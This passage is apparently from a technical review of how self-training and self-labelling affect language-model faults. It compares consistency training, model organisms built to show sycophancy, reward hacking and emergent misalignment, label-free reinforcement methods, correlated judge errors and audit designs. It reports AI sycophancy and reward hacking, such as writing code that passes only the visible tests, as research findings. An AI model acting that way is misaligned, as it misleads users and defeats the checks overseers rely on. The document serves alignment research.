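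BCT does not correct the neutral answer, though. GPT-3.5 got about 63 per cent of the neutral test questions right before training and 61.5 per cent afterwards. If the training questions were similarly hard, more than a third of the answers it was trained to repeat were wrong. A model that already gives a popular misconception as its neutral answer would learn to keep giving it even when a user suggests the correct answer.

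Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested BCT on newer models and added a version that works on a model's internal activity. Activation consistency training (ACT) minimises the average of

‖*h*(leading prompt) − *h*₀(neutral prompt)‖²

over the network's layers and the words that both prompts share at the end. Here *h* is the activity in the model under training and *h*₀ is the activity in the original model. The training never looks at a reply. It tries to make the model process the question as if the user had not given an opinion.

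A preliminary experiment supported the idea. When the researchers copied the neutral activity into Gemma 2 2B as it read a leading prompt, the model avoided the user's wrong answer 86 per cent of the time, up from 49. Training achieved part of that gain. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user.

| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT |
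|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

All the improvements are larger than the margin of error except ACT's on Gemini. Accuracy on neutral questions mostly held steady, although it fell by 2.5 points in Gemini after ACT. Irpan and colleagues warn that both methods assume the model behaves well on neutral prompts, and that if it doesn't, the training could make it "consistently *unsafe*". To avoid this, they kept only prompts on which the model originally behaved safely.

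### Models that were sycophantic to begin with

Africa and Mani tested what happens without that safeguard. They used model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known fault to study it. For each of four faults, they trained five models of 7 to 20 billion parameters five times each, with different random seeds, and two models of 70 billion parameters once each, for a total of 108 organisms.

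One fault was reward hacking, earning a high score without doing the task, for instance by writing code that passes only the visible tests. Another was emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that followed narrow training on risky financial advice. A third was a false shortcut, treating restaurant reviews as positive if they mention "ambiance".

To produce sycophancy, the researchers trained models on about 20 problems on greatest common divisors. They say the user proposes the right answer in each problem and the model confirms it, so every label is correct. But the models learned to confirm wrong answers too. On average, they agreed with 77.6 per cent of the wrong answers in the test. GPT-4o classified each reply as agreeing with the user or correcting the mistake.

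Each organism then labelled new prompts and trained on its own labels. Five methods produced the labels:

- Self-confidence takes three replies and keeps the one to which the model gives the highest average probability per word.
- Diverse decoding generates three replies in different ways, and a separate ranking model picks one.
- Multi-view consistency asks for a plain answer, a step-by-step answer and a structured one, and keeps the plain answer if it agrees with at least one of the others.
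- Self-refinement has the model draft a reply and then improve it.
- Self-rewarding has the model score its single reply from 0 to 5 and attaches the score to the reply.

BCT and ACT were the sixth and seventh methods. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in how often the smaller organisms showed each fault, so negative numbers are improvements. The last two rows are comparison runs.

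| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | False shortcut | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
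| Plain self-training | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |
| Selection by an outside reward model | −6.2 | −0.5 | +1.7 | +1.5 |

Africa and Mani report 602 runs of the seven methods, but their totals for the four faults add up to 682, apparently because the 602 excludes half of the BCT and ACT runs. Only 43 of the 174 sycophancy runs (25 per cent) reduced the fault, compared with 63 per cent of the runs for reward hacking, 72 per cent for emergent misalignment and 50 per cent for the false shortcut.

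The researchers overstate the result by treating the other 75 per cent of sycophancy runs as cases of amplification. They count a run as an improvement only if the fault became less common, so runs with no change are counted as amplification too. Many of these organisms already agreed with nearly every wrong answer and had little room to get worse. The average changes in sycophancy are more informative, but the changes varied a lot, with standard deviations between 12 and 17 points for the five labelling methods.

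### Why choosing high-scoring replies explains little

The obvious explanation is that the methods choose sycophantic replies. Africa and Mani analyse this for any method that generates *k* replies and keeps the one with the highest score. Let η(*s*) be the probability that a reply with score *s* shows a fault such as sycophancy. The probability that the chosen reply shows the fault is then the expected value of η at the highest of *k* scores. If η never falls as the score rises, choosing the top reply never makes the fault rarer, and neither does increasing *k*. If η never rises with the score, neither makes the fault more common.

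Suppose half of a model's replies get a high score, and 60 per cent of those are sycophantic, compared with 40 per cent of the low-scoring ones. Without selection, the rate of sycophancy is 50 per cent. If the model writes three replies and the highest-scoring one is chosen, there is a 7 in 8 chance that at least one has a high score, so the rate among chosen replies is 57.5 per cent. Writing more replies can't raise the rate above 60 per cent. If sycophancy were equally common among high- and low-scoring replies, selection wouldn't change the rate.

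The researchers measured these curves, and most varied by less than ten percentage points from the lowest scores to the highest, far too little to produce the 27.7-point fall in reward hacking under diverse decoding. In a separate test on one Llama model with the reward-hacking fault, the self-confidence method reduced the fault by 17.1 points when the model wrote only one reply, which left nothing to choose from, and by 9.8 points when it wrote sixteen.

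This is good evidence against selection as the main cause of the changes in reward hacking. The evidence is weaker for sycophancy, because the one-reply test did not include it and a curve that varies by nearly ten points could account for an average rise of 4.2. The analysis also does not apply to self-refinement and self-rewarding, which had the largest increases among the labelling methods, because neither chose between several replies in these experiments.

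### What the plain self-training control adds

Africa and Mani suggest that the main cause is distribution shift, meaning that the labels as a whole differ from the model's usual replies. They might be longer or more carefully explained, for example, even if nobody selected them for being less faulty. As evidence, Africa and Mani report that the average reduction shrank from 24.9 points to 2.4 when they replaced half of the labels for the reward-hacking fault with labels from a stronger, 70-billion-parameter model, so the labels' source apparently mattered more than their quality.

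Their own control makes this a poor explanation of sycophancy. In plain self-training, the model trains on its single most likely reply to each prompt, with no scoring, filtering or revision. This reduced reward hacking about as much as several of the more elaborate methods did, but changed sycophancy by only −0.7 points, so training on its own output was evidently not enough to make the model more sycophantic. The researchers conclude that distribution shift mostly explains why the unstable faults faded, and that scoring and selection contribute to the rise in sycophancy.

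"Distribution shift" is also too broad a term to settle the question. The researchers define it as the KL divergence between the labels and the model's usual replies. This measures how much the two differ but not in what way, so choosing the most flattering reply also counts as a distribution shift.

Africa and Mani acknowledge a flaw in the comparison. Plain self-training uses the model's most likely reply, while most of the other methods sample replies at random, so the difference in sycophancy could come from the sampling. Comparing plain self-training with multi-view consistency mostly avoids this problem, because both generate replies without randomness. Their labels are nearly the same, except that multi-view consistency drops answers that changed when the model had to give them in another format. In runs matched by model and seed, multi-view consistency raised sycophancy by 7.2 points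 more than plain self-training did. Filtering out the answers that changed would have this effect if agreeing with the user were the model's most stable behavior. But the *p*-value was 0.042 and this was one of several such comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance.

The researchers explain this more broadly by describing sycophancy as a stable fault and reward hacking as an unstable one. They found that sycophantic replies follow a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking takes many forms. When 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models with the same fault labelled the same prompts, their labels differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But this compares two models rather than one model under different wordings, and replies about greatest common divisors would probably be similar anyway.

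The explanation fits the other faults less well. A rule that "ambiance" means a good review seems very stable, but on average the training neither strengthened nor weakened it. In the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose by 23 points instead of falling. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models cheat more coherently, which is plausible, but they did not predict it, and they had only ten runs at that size for each fault.

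### When the neutral answer is already sycophantic

The two groups of experiments are compatible if BCT and ACT simply copy a model's neutral behaviour to leading prompts. Suppose a model gives in to the user on 60 per cent of leading prompts but shows the same fault in only 10 per cent of its replies to the neutral versions. Perfect training would lower the rate on leading prompts from 60 to 10 per cent. If the neutral replies showed the fault 90 per cent of the time, the same training would raise that rate from 60 to 90 per cent.

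Africa and Mani reconcile the findings by noting that Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models, whose neutral replies were usually sound, whereas their own model organisms were already so sycophantic that their neutral replies were often sycophantic too. They therefore recommend reducing sycophancy by other means before any consistency training.

The logic is sound, but it does not fit their example. Their neutral prompt is only a request for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. It includes no proposed answer for the model to agree with, so even a wrong reply could hardly be sycophantic.

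The training may instead have damaged the models. In the experiments by Irpan and colleagues, the neutral and leading prompts end with the same question, so ACT compares the model's activity on identical words. In Africa and Mani's example, the two prompts share almost no wording, and matching activity across unrelated words could disrupt much else in the model. One of their tables gives average scores on the multiple-choice MMLU questions of 26 per cent after BCT and 28 per cent after ACT, where guessing would give 25. Another table conflicts with these figures, so the extent of the damage is unclear. If it was severe, some models may have stopped reward hacking because they were no longer able to do it. GPT-4o also had to classify every reply as agreeing or correcting, even if the reply made no sense. ACT had the largest average increase in sycophancy of the seven methods, at 18.8 points,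 but this result is less trustworthy than some of the others.

Praise for someone's work is a clearer case of a sycophantic answer to a neutral prompt. A user who writes "What do you think of my poem?" has stated no opinion, but a flattering model may praise the poem anyway. BCT could stop the model from adding more praise when the user says "I really like this poem", but it could not remove praise already in the reply to the neutral prompt.

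### How far the warning extends

The increase under the five labelling methods comes almost entirely from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points. It fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version, which Meta had already trained to act as an assistant. The average change over all five smaller models was an increase of 4.2 points. The base Llama contributes about 4 of those points, so the other four models must have averaged close to zero.

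Africa and Mani conclude that training on human feedback protects a model against this effect. One pair of Llama models is little evidence for that, especially as two of the four models with almost no average change, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, also seem to be base versions. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, sycophancy rose by 8.2 points on average but fell in 4 of the 10 runs. The result matters for methods such as ICM that use base models as labellers, although a base model trained to agree about greatest common divisors is not a typical labeller.

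Self-labelling may not be the cause. In another comparison, the faulty organisms still wrote the replies, but a separately trained reward model, Skywork, chose the best ones. Only 2 of 20 runs reduced sycophancy, and the average rose by 1.5 points. If an outside judge produces a similar pattern, the problem may lie in preferences that many kinds of judges share. However, the rise was small, and runs that left sycophancy unchanged are again counted as failures.

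### Human labels can reward agreement too

Human preference labels, the usual alternative to self-made ones, also have this bias. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 described how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the researchers calculated how well each feature predicted the human choice. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies.

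Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants trained on human feedback, and all five showed sycophancy. When challenged, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. They also optimised replies against the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, which increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. These replies were less truthful than those the same preference model chose when the user's prompt explicitly asked for the truth.

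Later evidence suggests the bias is weaker and depends on how developers collect the labels. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated deserved from undeserved agreement in three collections of human comparisons. In the Anthropic data, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries.

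When users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. In many other cases, people preferred agreement because the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that even these labels could teach a model that agreement in general earns a reward. Africa and Mani's model organisms seem to have learned sycophancy in much the same way, from confirming correct answers.

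*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how training on preferences can strengthen sycophancy. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) summarises the condition for this, which is that replies endorsing the user's view already tend to score well. Training then amplifies that connection. The condition resembles Africa and Mani's condition for selection by score, and it applies whether the scores come from people or from a model.

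Instructions to an AI judge can also introduce the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model for 1,000 steps with judges that followed written scoring rules. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher when the rules emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony than when the rules played them down. The researchers had looked for values likely to have this effect. Values picked at random sometimes raised sycophancy and sometimes lowered it.

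### Training on self-made preference pairs

*Self-Augmented Preference Alignment for Sycophancy Reduction in LLMs* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2025) comes close to directly testing self-made preference labels. In the study, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions in which a user suggests an answer, sometimes a wrong one. The model then trained on these examples to prefer the correct answer over the alternative.

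After training on the self-made examples, the model lost only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer, compared with 5.6 points for the same model trained on examples adapted from Chua and colleagues' data. The self-made examples worked less well when the user doubted the correct answer. Accuracy then fell by 3.8 points, whereas it rose by 1.8 with the adapted examples. Chen and colleagues give no score for the model before this training, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The experiment shows that training on self-made labels does not have to entrench sycophancy, but these examples were designed specifically to teach the model to check users' suggestions, which a general search for coherent verdicts would not be designed to do.

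Irpan and colleagues also used direct preference optimization to train models on pairs of their own replies. The chosen reply was the model's answer to the neutral prompt and the rejected reply was its answer to the leading one. This apparently made Gemma 2 2B less sycophantic and Gemini 2.5 Flash more so. The rate at which the model avoided the user's wrong answer rose from 48.9 to 72.0 per cent for Gemma but fell from 86.0 to 73.0 per cent for Gemini. Gemini may have got worse because it usually resisted the user already, so both replies often contained the same answer and the training penalised a good reply.

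Neither experiment used an assistant trained on labels from a method like ICM. Wen and colleagues trained an assistant with Claude 4 Sonnet's labels, and it matched its human-labelled counterpart in average reward, but average reward does not measure sycophancy separately. Most of the label-free methods that Canavan and colleagues tested lost accuracy when a prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions, which is some reason for concern.

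A more direct test would train two assistants from the same base model, one on coherent self-made labels and the other on human labels, and compare how often each accepts a false claim. It should also compare how much each praises a user's poor work, because removing a stated opinion from the prompt would not expose this flattery.

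## Outside checks that can stop a wrong label from reinforcing itself

Fixes for self-training differ most in how much information they bring in from outside the model. Some only change how the model's own votes become rewards. Others add a person, a written rule, a second model or a program that checks calculations.

### Exploration keeps answers alive but does not reorder them

Under majority-vote training, a right answer in second place soon stops appearing in the samples. Exploration means any change to training that keeps a model trying several answers, such as a bonus for rare ones. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculated how large the bonus must be. If an answer turns up *N* times among *G* samples, each of those samples gets an extra

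*c* × log(*G*/*N*),

where *c* sets the strength. Suppose seven of eight solutions give 14 as the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and one gives 7. Each solution in the majority earns 1 point plus a bonus of 0.13*c*. The lone solution earns only its bonus, 2.08*c*. It comes out ahead if *c* is greater than 1/log 7, or about 0.51. Below that value, training finishes off the rare answer.

The usual training algorithm also divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. A bonus added after this division has to be two to three times as large as one added before it, so a setting that works in one program can fail in another.

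Hwang and Hwang tested this on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that a small Qwen model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. Without a bonus, between 66 and 79 per cent of the problems they tracked had collapsed onto one answer after 200 steps. With *c* at 0.6 and the bonus added before the division, at most 2 per cent had collapsed. At least one of 32 attempts was right on 71.0 per cent of the problems with the bonus, compared with 56.1 per cent without it, but single attempts were right 36.5 per cent of the time, compared with 48.1 per cent without it.

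The same paper, released in November 2026, proves that exploration of this kind cannot overturn a wrong majority if training treats all answers alike, meaning that swapping the names of two answers would only swap what happens to them. Suppose a wrong answer starts at 40 per cent and the right one at 35. To overtake the wrong answer, the right one must first draw level with it. Training changes two level answers equally, so they would stay level from then on. The equations also allow only one path through any given point, so two answers that are level at one moment must always have been level. Because these two started at different levels, the right answer can never draw level with the wrong one or overtake it.

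The proof covers the average update for a single question. In real training, chance in an early vote or parameters shared with other questions can change the leading answer. In one of Hwang and Hwang's experiments, some questions that had already collapsed switched to a different answer. Exploration allows such changes but doesn't make a change towards the truth more likely.

The surviving right answers are useful only if something can pick them out. When a separately trained reward model chose among 32 attempts at each problem, it picked a right answer on 56.9 per cent of problems after self-training with the bonus, 52.6 per cent after self-training without it, and 60.3 per cent when the attempts came from the model before self-training. On these deliberately awkward problems, a developer with a good outside selector would have done better to skip the self-training.

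### Two ways to trust the vote less

Lin, Kuai and colleagues propose TTRL-Guard in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. The method is meant to intervene before the right answer disappears. It tracks how often the majority answer to each question changes from step to step, which requires no gold labels. While the majority answer keeps changing, the method lowers the reward for matching it and gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. Once a contested question has settled firmly on one answer, the method skips some updates on that question to reduce how much it reinforces a possibly wrong answer.

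On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method raised average accuracy over four maths benchmarks from 42.3 per cent with plain majority voting to 45.5. The share of MATH-500 problems on which a small Llama model got worse during training fell from 60.2 to 28.0 per cent. The method was much better at preventing losses than at producing gains. For every hundred problems on which the Llama model still got worse, it learned to solve about three others.

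The exact shares are doubtful. According to the paper, the model learned fewer than 1 per cent of the problems, and those that got worse under plain voting lost 63 percentage points on average. It is hard to see how overall accuracy on MATH-500 could still have risen from 43.9 to 52.1 per cent.

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, use disagreement between two versions of the same model. In their method, RLER, each version writes eight solutions to a question and the votes go into one pool. The reward for an answer is

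(1 − α) × its share of the votes + α × (1 if it leads, otherwise 0),

where α is the pool's confidence in the leading answer. If 14 has 60 per cent of the votes, 7 has 30 per cent and α is 0.6, a solution that gives 14 earns 0.84 and one that gives 7 earns 0.12. A plain vote would give them 1 and 0. The method also trains on fewer solutions from an uncertain majority. Each version trains on different questions, which keeps their mistakes from becoming identical, and the researchers merge the two into one model at the end.

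They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO problems and averaged its accuracy over six maths benchmarks.

| Training | Single attempts right (%) | At least one of eight right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Model acting as judge | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Best rival without labels | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| RLER | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| Gold labels | 38.9 | 55.5 |

RLER made up most of the difference between majority voting and gold labels. The 6.2 per cent improvement in the paper's abstract is a relative gain over the best rival, and amounts to 2.2 points. But the model still lost some right answers that it could originally reach within eight attempts. When the pooled majority was wrong, the rewards were still off by about 0.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. If both versions give 95 per cent of their votes to the same wrong answer, the formula gives that answer almost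 the full reward.

In a side experiment on arithmetic, Tan, Yuan and colleagues held the total amount of reward error fixed and varied its direction. The model performed better when some right answers went unrewarded than when some wrong answers were rewarded. A developer who doubts a label may therefore do better to leave it out than to guess.

### Checking the vote with a tool

In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues check a model's solutions by running code, because the result of a calculation does not depend on how many solutions agree. A second language model turns each solution into a short Python program and runs it. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, that solution gets extra votes (five instead of one in the best setting).

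In the greatest-common-divisor example, where 14 has five votes and 7 has three, the correct answer, 7, wins by seven votes to five if just one of the three right solutions passes the check and none of the wrong ones do.

The checks changed the majority answer on 5.40 per cent of questions for AIME 2024, 10.75 per cent for AMC and 12.87 per cent for MATH-500. These may be shares of all questions or only of those with a wrong majority. Some of the new answers may also have been wrong, so the figures are not correction rates. The model that wrote the checks judged solutions correctly only about 73 to 75 per cent of the time, so giving extra votes to solutions that passed worked better than discarding every solution that failed.

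Even with this unreliable checker, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024 rose to 20.8 per cent, compared with 15.8 per cent for plain voting. It reached 18.3 per cent when the same checker could not run code. The checker itself scored only 1.7 per cent on AIME, so its own maths ability can hardly explain the gain.

The benefit was much larger on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A program can check solutions to these puzzles exactly. The model solved 52.1 per cent of them before training, 48.6 per cent after majority-vote training, and 78.5 per cent after training with verified votes.

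It also matters when the tool is used. When the researchers let the model call the tool while solving problems and then took an ordinary majority vote, training went worse than without the tool. Faulty code introduced new errors, and training on the majority answers rewarded those too.

### Labels that several models agree on

Other models are easier to find than exact tools. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had a model write eight solutions to each of 6,000 school maths problems. One run trained the model on solutions that matched its own majority answer, another on solutions that matched the answer three models from other families agreed on, and a third on solutions that matched the gold labels. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

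| Source of the labels | 1.5B model, MATH-500 | 1.5B model, GSM8K | 7B model, MATH-500 | 7B model, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own majority | +1.5 | −2.3 | +9.0 | +3.7 |
| Agreement among other models | +4.5 | −1.3 | +8.5 | +5.7 |
| Gold labels | +5.5 | +0.3 | +10.5 | +1.7 |

On MATH-500, training the small model on other models' labels gave most of the gain that gold labels gave, and three times the gain from its own majority votes. For the larger model, its own votes worked about as well as other models' labels. Liu argues that a stronger model's majority answer is already reliable, while a weak model's majority repeats its mistakes. The outside models may also have been better at maths than the small model, since two of the three had 7 billion parameters and specialised in maths. Each condition was run only once, and on GSM8K the larger model gained least from gold labels,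 so differences of a point or two mean little.

The method depends on other models making different mistakes. Liu measured the correlation between errors, which is 1 if two models always fail on the same questions and 0 if their failures are unrelated. It averaged 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for different models from one family, and 0.47 across families. Using models from other families helps, but their errors are still far from independent.

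Some mistakes remain invisible however closely anyone examines the votes, because every model gives the same wrong answer. Liu's formula for how often this happens is

*s*^*M* × (probability that all *M* models are wrong),

where *s* is the chance that a wrong model gives the most popular wrong answer. Take four models that are each right 80 per cent of the time, with an error correlation of 0.47. Under Liu's assumptions, all four are wrong on about 6.4 per cent of questions, compared with 0.16 per cent if their errors were independent. If *s* is 0.5, they agree on a wrong answer to about 0.4 per cent of all questions. If *s* is 0.9, as it might be for a popular misconception, the figure is 4.2 per cent.

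Liu's measurements vary by subject in the same way. When four models all agreed, they were right 99.5 per cent of the time on MATH-500, but only 76.9 per cent on graduate-level science and 70.2 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with ten options per question. On one chemistry question, all four gave the energy per mole, which is the textbook convention, but the answer key listed it per gram.

### Why a larger panel may not help

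In a more discouraging example, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

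Tan, Sun and colleagues found that a Llama model repeated less than a tenth of a Qwen model's stable errors. This seems to conflict with the previous result, but they used open questions, which allow many more wrong answers than multiple choice does. A preference pair allows only one wrong verdict, so any two judges that are wrong about a pair agree.

Model judges also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

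*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand such judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. If this trend continues, other models will become less useful outside checks as they improve.

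A different type of judge may not catch a model's wrong labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares how well specialised decision models and language models grade work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Possible causes include overly literal reading, similar training, or criteria that left out conventions the human graders took for granted.

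### What carries over to preferences

None of the gains above came from training on preferences. In that setting, an exploration bonus could keep a judge's slight preference for longer replies from deciding almost every pair, which would also preserve real disagreement between readers, but it could not remove the preference. TTRL-Guard and RLER might slow the same drift, but only where verdicts change between steps or the two versions disagree. They would miss a mild preference that both versions share across thousands of pairs.

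Software tools can check the factual parts of a preference judgement, such as whether an assistant really attached the sudoku it claims to have attached or whether 14 divides 21, but they can't decide whether a reply is tactful. A developer could give these checks precedence over the model's judgement on factual points and ask the model to judge only the rest. This would help most with sycophancy about facts, but would do little about flattery of a bad poem or a habit of mentioning goblins.

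A panel of models could expose a quirk specific to one model, such as favouring goblins, because the others are unlikely to share it. The panel is less likely to catch faults that most assistants learned from similar human feedback, such as rewarding agreement. Someone still has to supply information about what people want.

### A small set of trusted human judgements

A few hundred careful judgements can help decide when to stop training, which labelling method to use and how far to trust a panel of judges, even though they are too few to label a large training set. Shafayat and colleagues used a few gold labels to decide when to stop. Hossain and colleagues recommend choosing the voting rule on trusted examples before applying it to new data, because the best rule depends on whether most judges share an error or only a few do. Liu found that a few hundred labelled problems were enough to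 predict a panel's accuracy fairly closely.

The trusted examples should come from the task itself, because gold labels from easier tasks did not reliably help the probes that Canavan and colleagues tested. Several people should judge each pair, with time to check the facts, and they should record their disagreements instead of forcing a winner. Otherwise the trusted set may contain the same preference for agreement that Sharma and colleagues found in ordinary human labels.

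A small set of trusted judgements gives only a rough estimate of a model's overall accuracy. If the model matches 80 per cent of 300 judgements, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, so a two-point decline would easily go unnoticed.

The direction of the disagreements can reveal a shared error even when overall accuracy looks normal. Suppose the model and the people disagree on 60 of the 300 pairs. If length didn't affect either side's choices, the model would choose the longer reply in about 30 of the 60, and chance would rarely move that count outside 22 to 38. A count of 42 would be good evidence of a shared error. In Wilson and colleagues' terms, this tests whether the mistakes add up or cancel out.

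### Written principles and how the model reads them

Written principles also bring in human judgement, and they can cover far more pairs of replies than people can label. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), the model chose between two replies by applying a short principle drawn from a list. These choices replaced human labels for harmlessness, while people still labelled helpfulness.

A principle can determine which answer to prefer when coherence alone does not. In the sudoku example, the rule "do not claim to have attached something you have not" favours the honest reply. In terms of the exploration proof, the rule stops training from treating all answers alike.

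However, the same model has to interpret the rule. If it has learned to treat warmth as part of helpfulness, it can read "choose the more helpful reply" as a reason to prefer flattery, and training will then reinforce that reading. When Canavan and colleagues varied their prompts, the results suggested that instructions have limited effect on how a model interprets a rule. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, language models still graded more harshly than people did after being instructed to pay attention to scope and negation.

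The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, and uses in training, mostly explains why the model should behave in certain ways, whereas the earlier version listed separate principles. It keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases and generally gives safety priority when aims conflict, partly because a current model may have flawed values and not detect them. Explaining the reasons should help a model handle cases that no list covers, but it also leaves the model more to interpret.

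Developers can directly check how a model interprets a principle by writing pairs of replies on which two plausible readings give opposite verdicts, such as a blunt reply that corrects a user's arithmetic and a kind one that confirms the mistake. People should judge these pairs before they see the model's verdicts, so that a fluent explanation does not sway them. If the model's verdicts keep differing from theirs in the same direction, developers can rewrite the principle or add examples, then test new pairs. They have to repeat the review after each round of training, because an update can change how the model interprets the same words.

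### Comparing the model before and after training

Yang and colleagues include independent audits in what people must still provide as they withdraw from day-to-day labelling. They warn that a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other while performance by any independent standard stagnates or falls. An audit for entrenchment should therefore check both the labels and the model against a standard set independently of both.

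The simplest audit is to give the same test to the model before and after self-training, and to a control trained on human labels from the same starting point. The control helps because earlier training also affects the result. Africa and Mani suspect, for example, that earlier training on human feedback may protect the model. The audit should track each question separately, because improvements on some questions can hide right answers that became wrong when all the results are averaged.

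*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applies several sycophancy tests across the stages of training. One counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Another uses forum posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. The model counts as sycophantic if it clears someone the forum's members blamed, or if it clears both people in a dispute when each presents their side. The two-sided test needs no gold label and can detect flattery even when the user has not stated an opinion about the answer.

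The first test can mislead after self-training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that the rate of changed answers mixes up how far a user's claim moves a model and how confident the model already was. Suppose a model gives the right answer with 73 per cent probability, and a user's objection lowers this to 27 per cent. Self-training then raises the starting probability to 95 per cent. The same shift in log-odds now lowers it only to 73 per cent, so the model keeps its answer. The test would suggest that the sycophancy was gone, although the user's objection has as much influence as before. Majority-vote training makes a model more confident in its most common answers, so an audit should record the model's confidence before and after the objection.

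The wording of the test also affects the score. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) notes that each sycophancy benchmark fixes the number of turns and the form of the objection, although results change substantially depending on whether the user's view is phrased as a question or an assertion. Auditors should use several wordings, and the same ones in both tests.

### Planting known biases

Developers can plant a known bias to test whether the training loop removes errors or strengthens them. They label a small share of pairs by a fixed rule, such as "the longer reply wins", run several rounds of self-training, and measure whether the model's preference for length grows, persists or fades. Researchers have run versions of this test by starting ICM with wrong labels and by building sycophantic model organisms. The test should include a stable, shared bias as well as random errors, because a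 loop that corrects random errors may still amplify the bias.

Developers can also test auditors by planting errors. If auditors find only 45 of 60 wrong labels planted among the ones they check, they probably miss about a quarter of similar errors. But developers can plant only the biases they think of, and an obvious bias based on length may be much easier to find than a subtle preference for deferential replies.

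### What 300 clean checks can show

Suppose reviewers check 300 randomly chosen labels and find no faults. If a fraction *p* of all labels is faulty, the chance of this result is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

If the fault rate is 1 per cent, the chance of finding no faults in 300 checks is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. A higher rate would make a clean sample even less likely, so a developer who finds no faults can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks. If reviewers catch only three-quarters of the faults, it rises to about 1.3 per cent.

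A rare fault can easily pass a limit of 1 per cent. If 0.2 per cent of labels are faulty, a sample of 300 has a 55 per cent chance of containing none of them, yet a million preference pairs would contain 2,000. These may do little harm if the errors are unrelated, but they would reinforce the same behaviour if they all rewarded praise for a user's bad poem. Africa and Mani made models sycophantic with about 20 examples, although the models trained on nothing else at that stage. Requests for comments on poems may also be much more common among users than in the training data.

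Sampling by type of error is a much better way to find such a fault. If requests for feedback on creative work make up 0.2 per cent of the pairs, a random sample of 300 will contain fewer than one on average. A reviewer who checks 30 of them has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one error, even if only a tenth of their labels are wrong.

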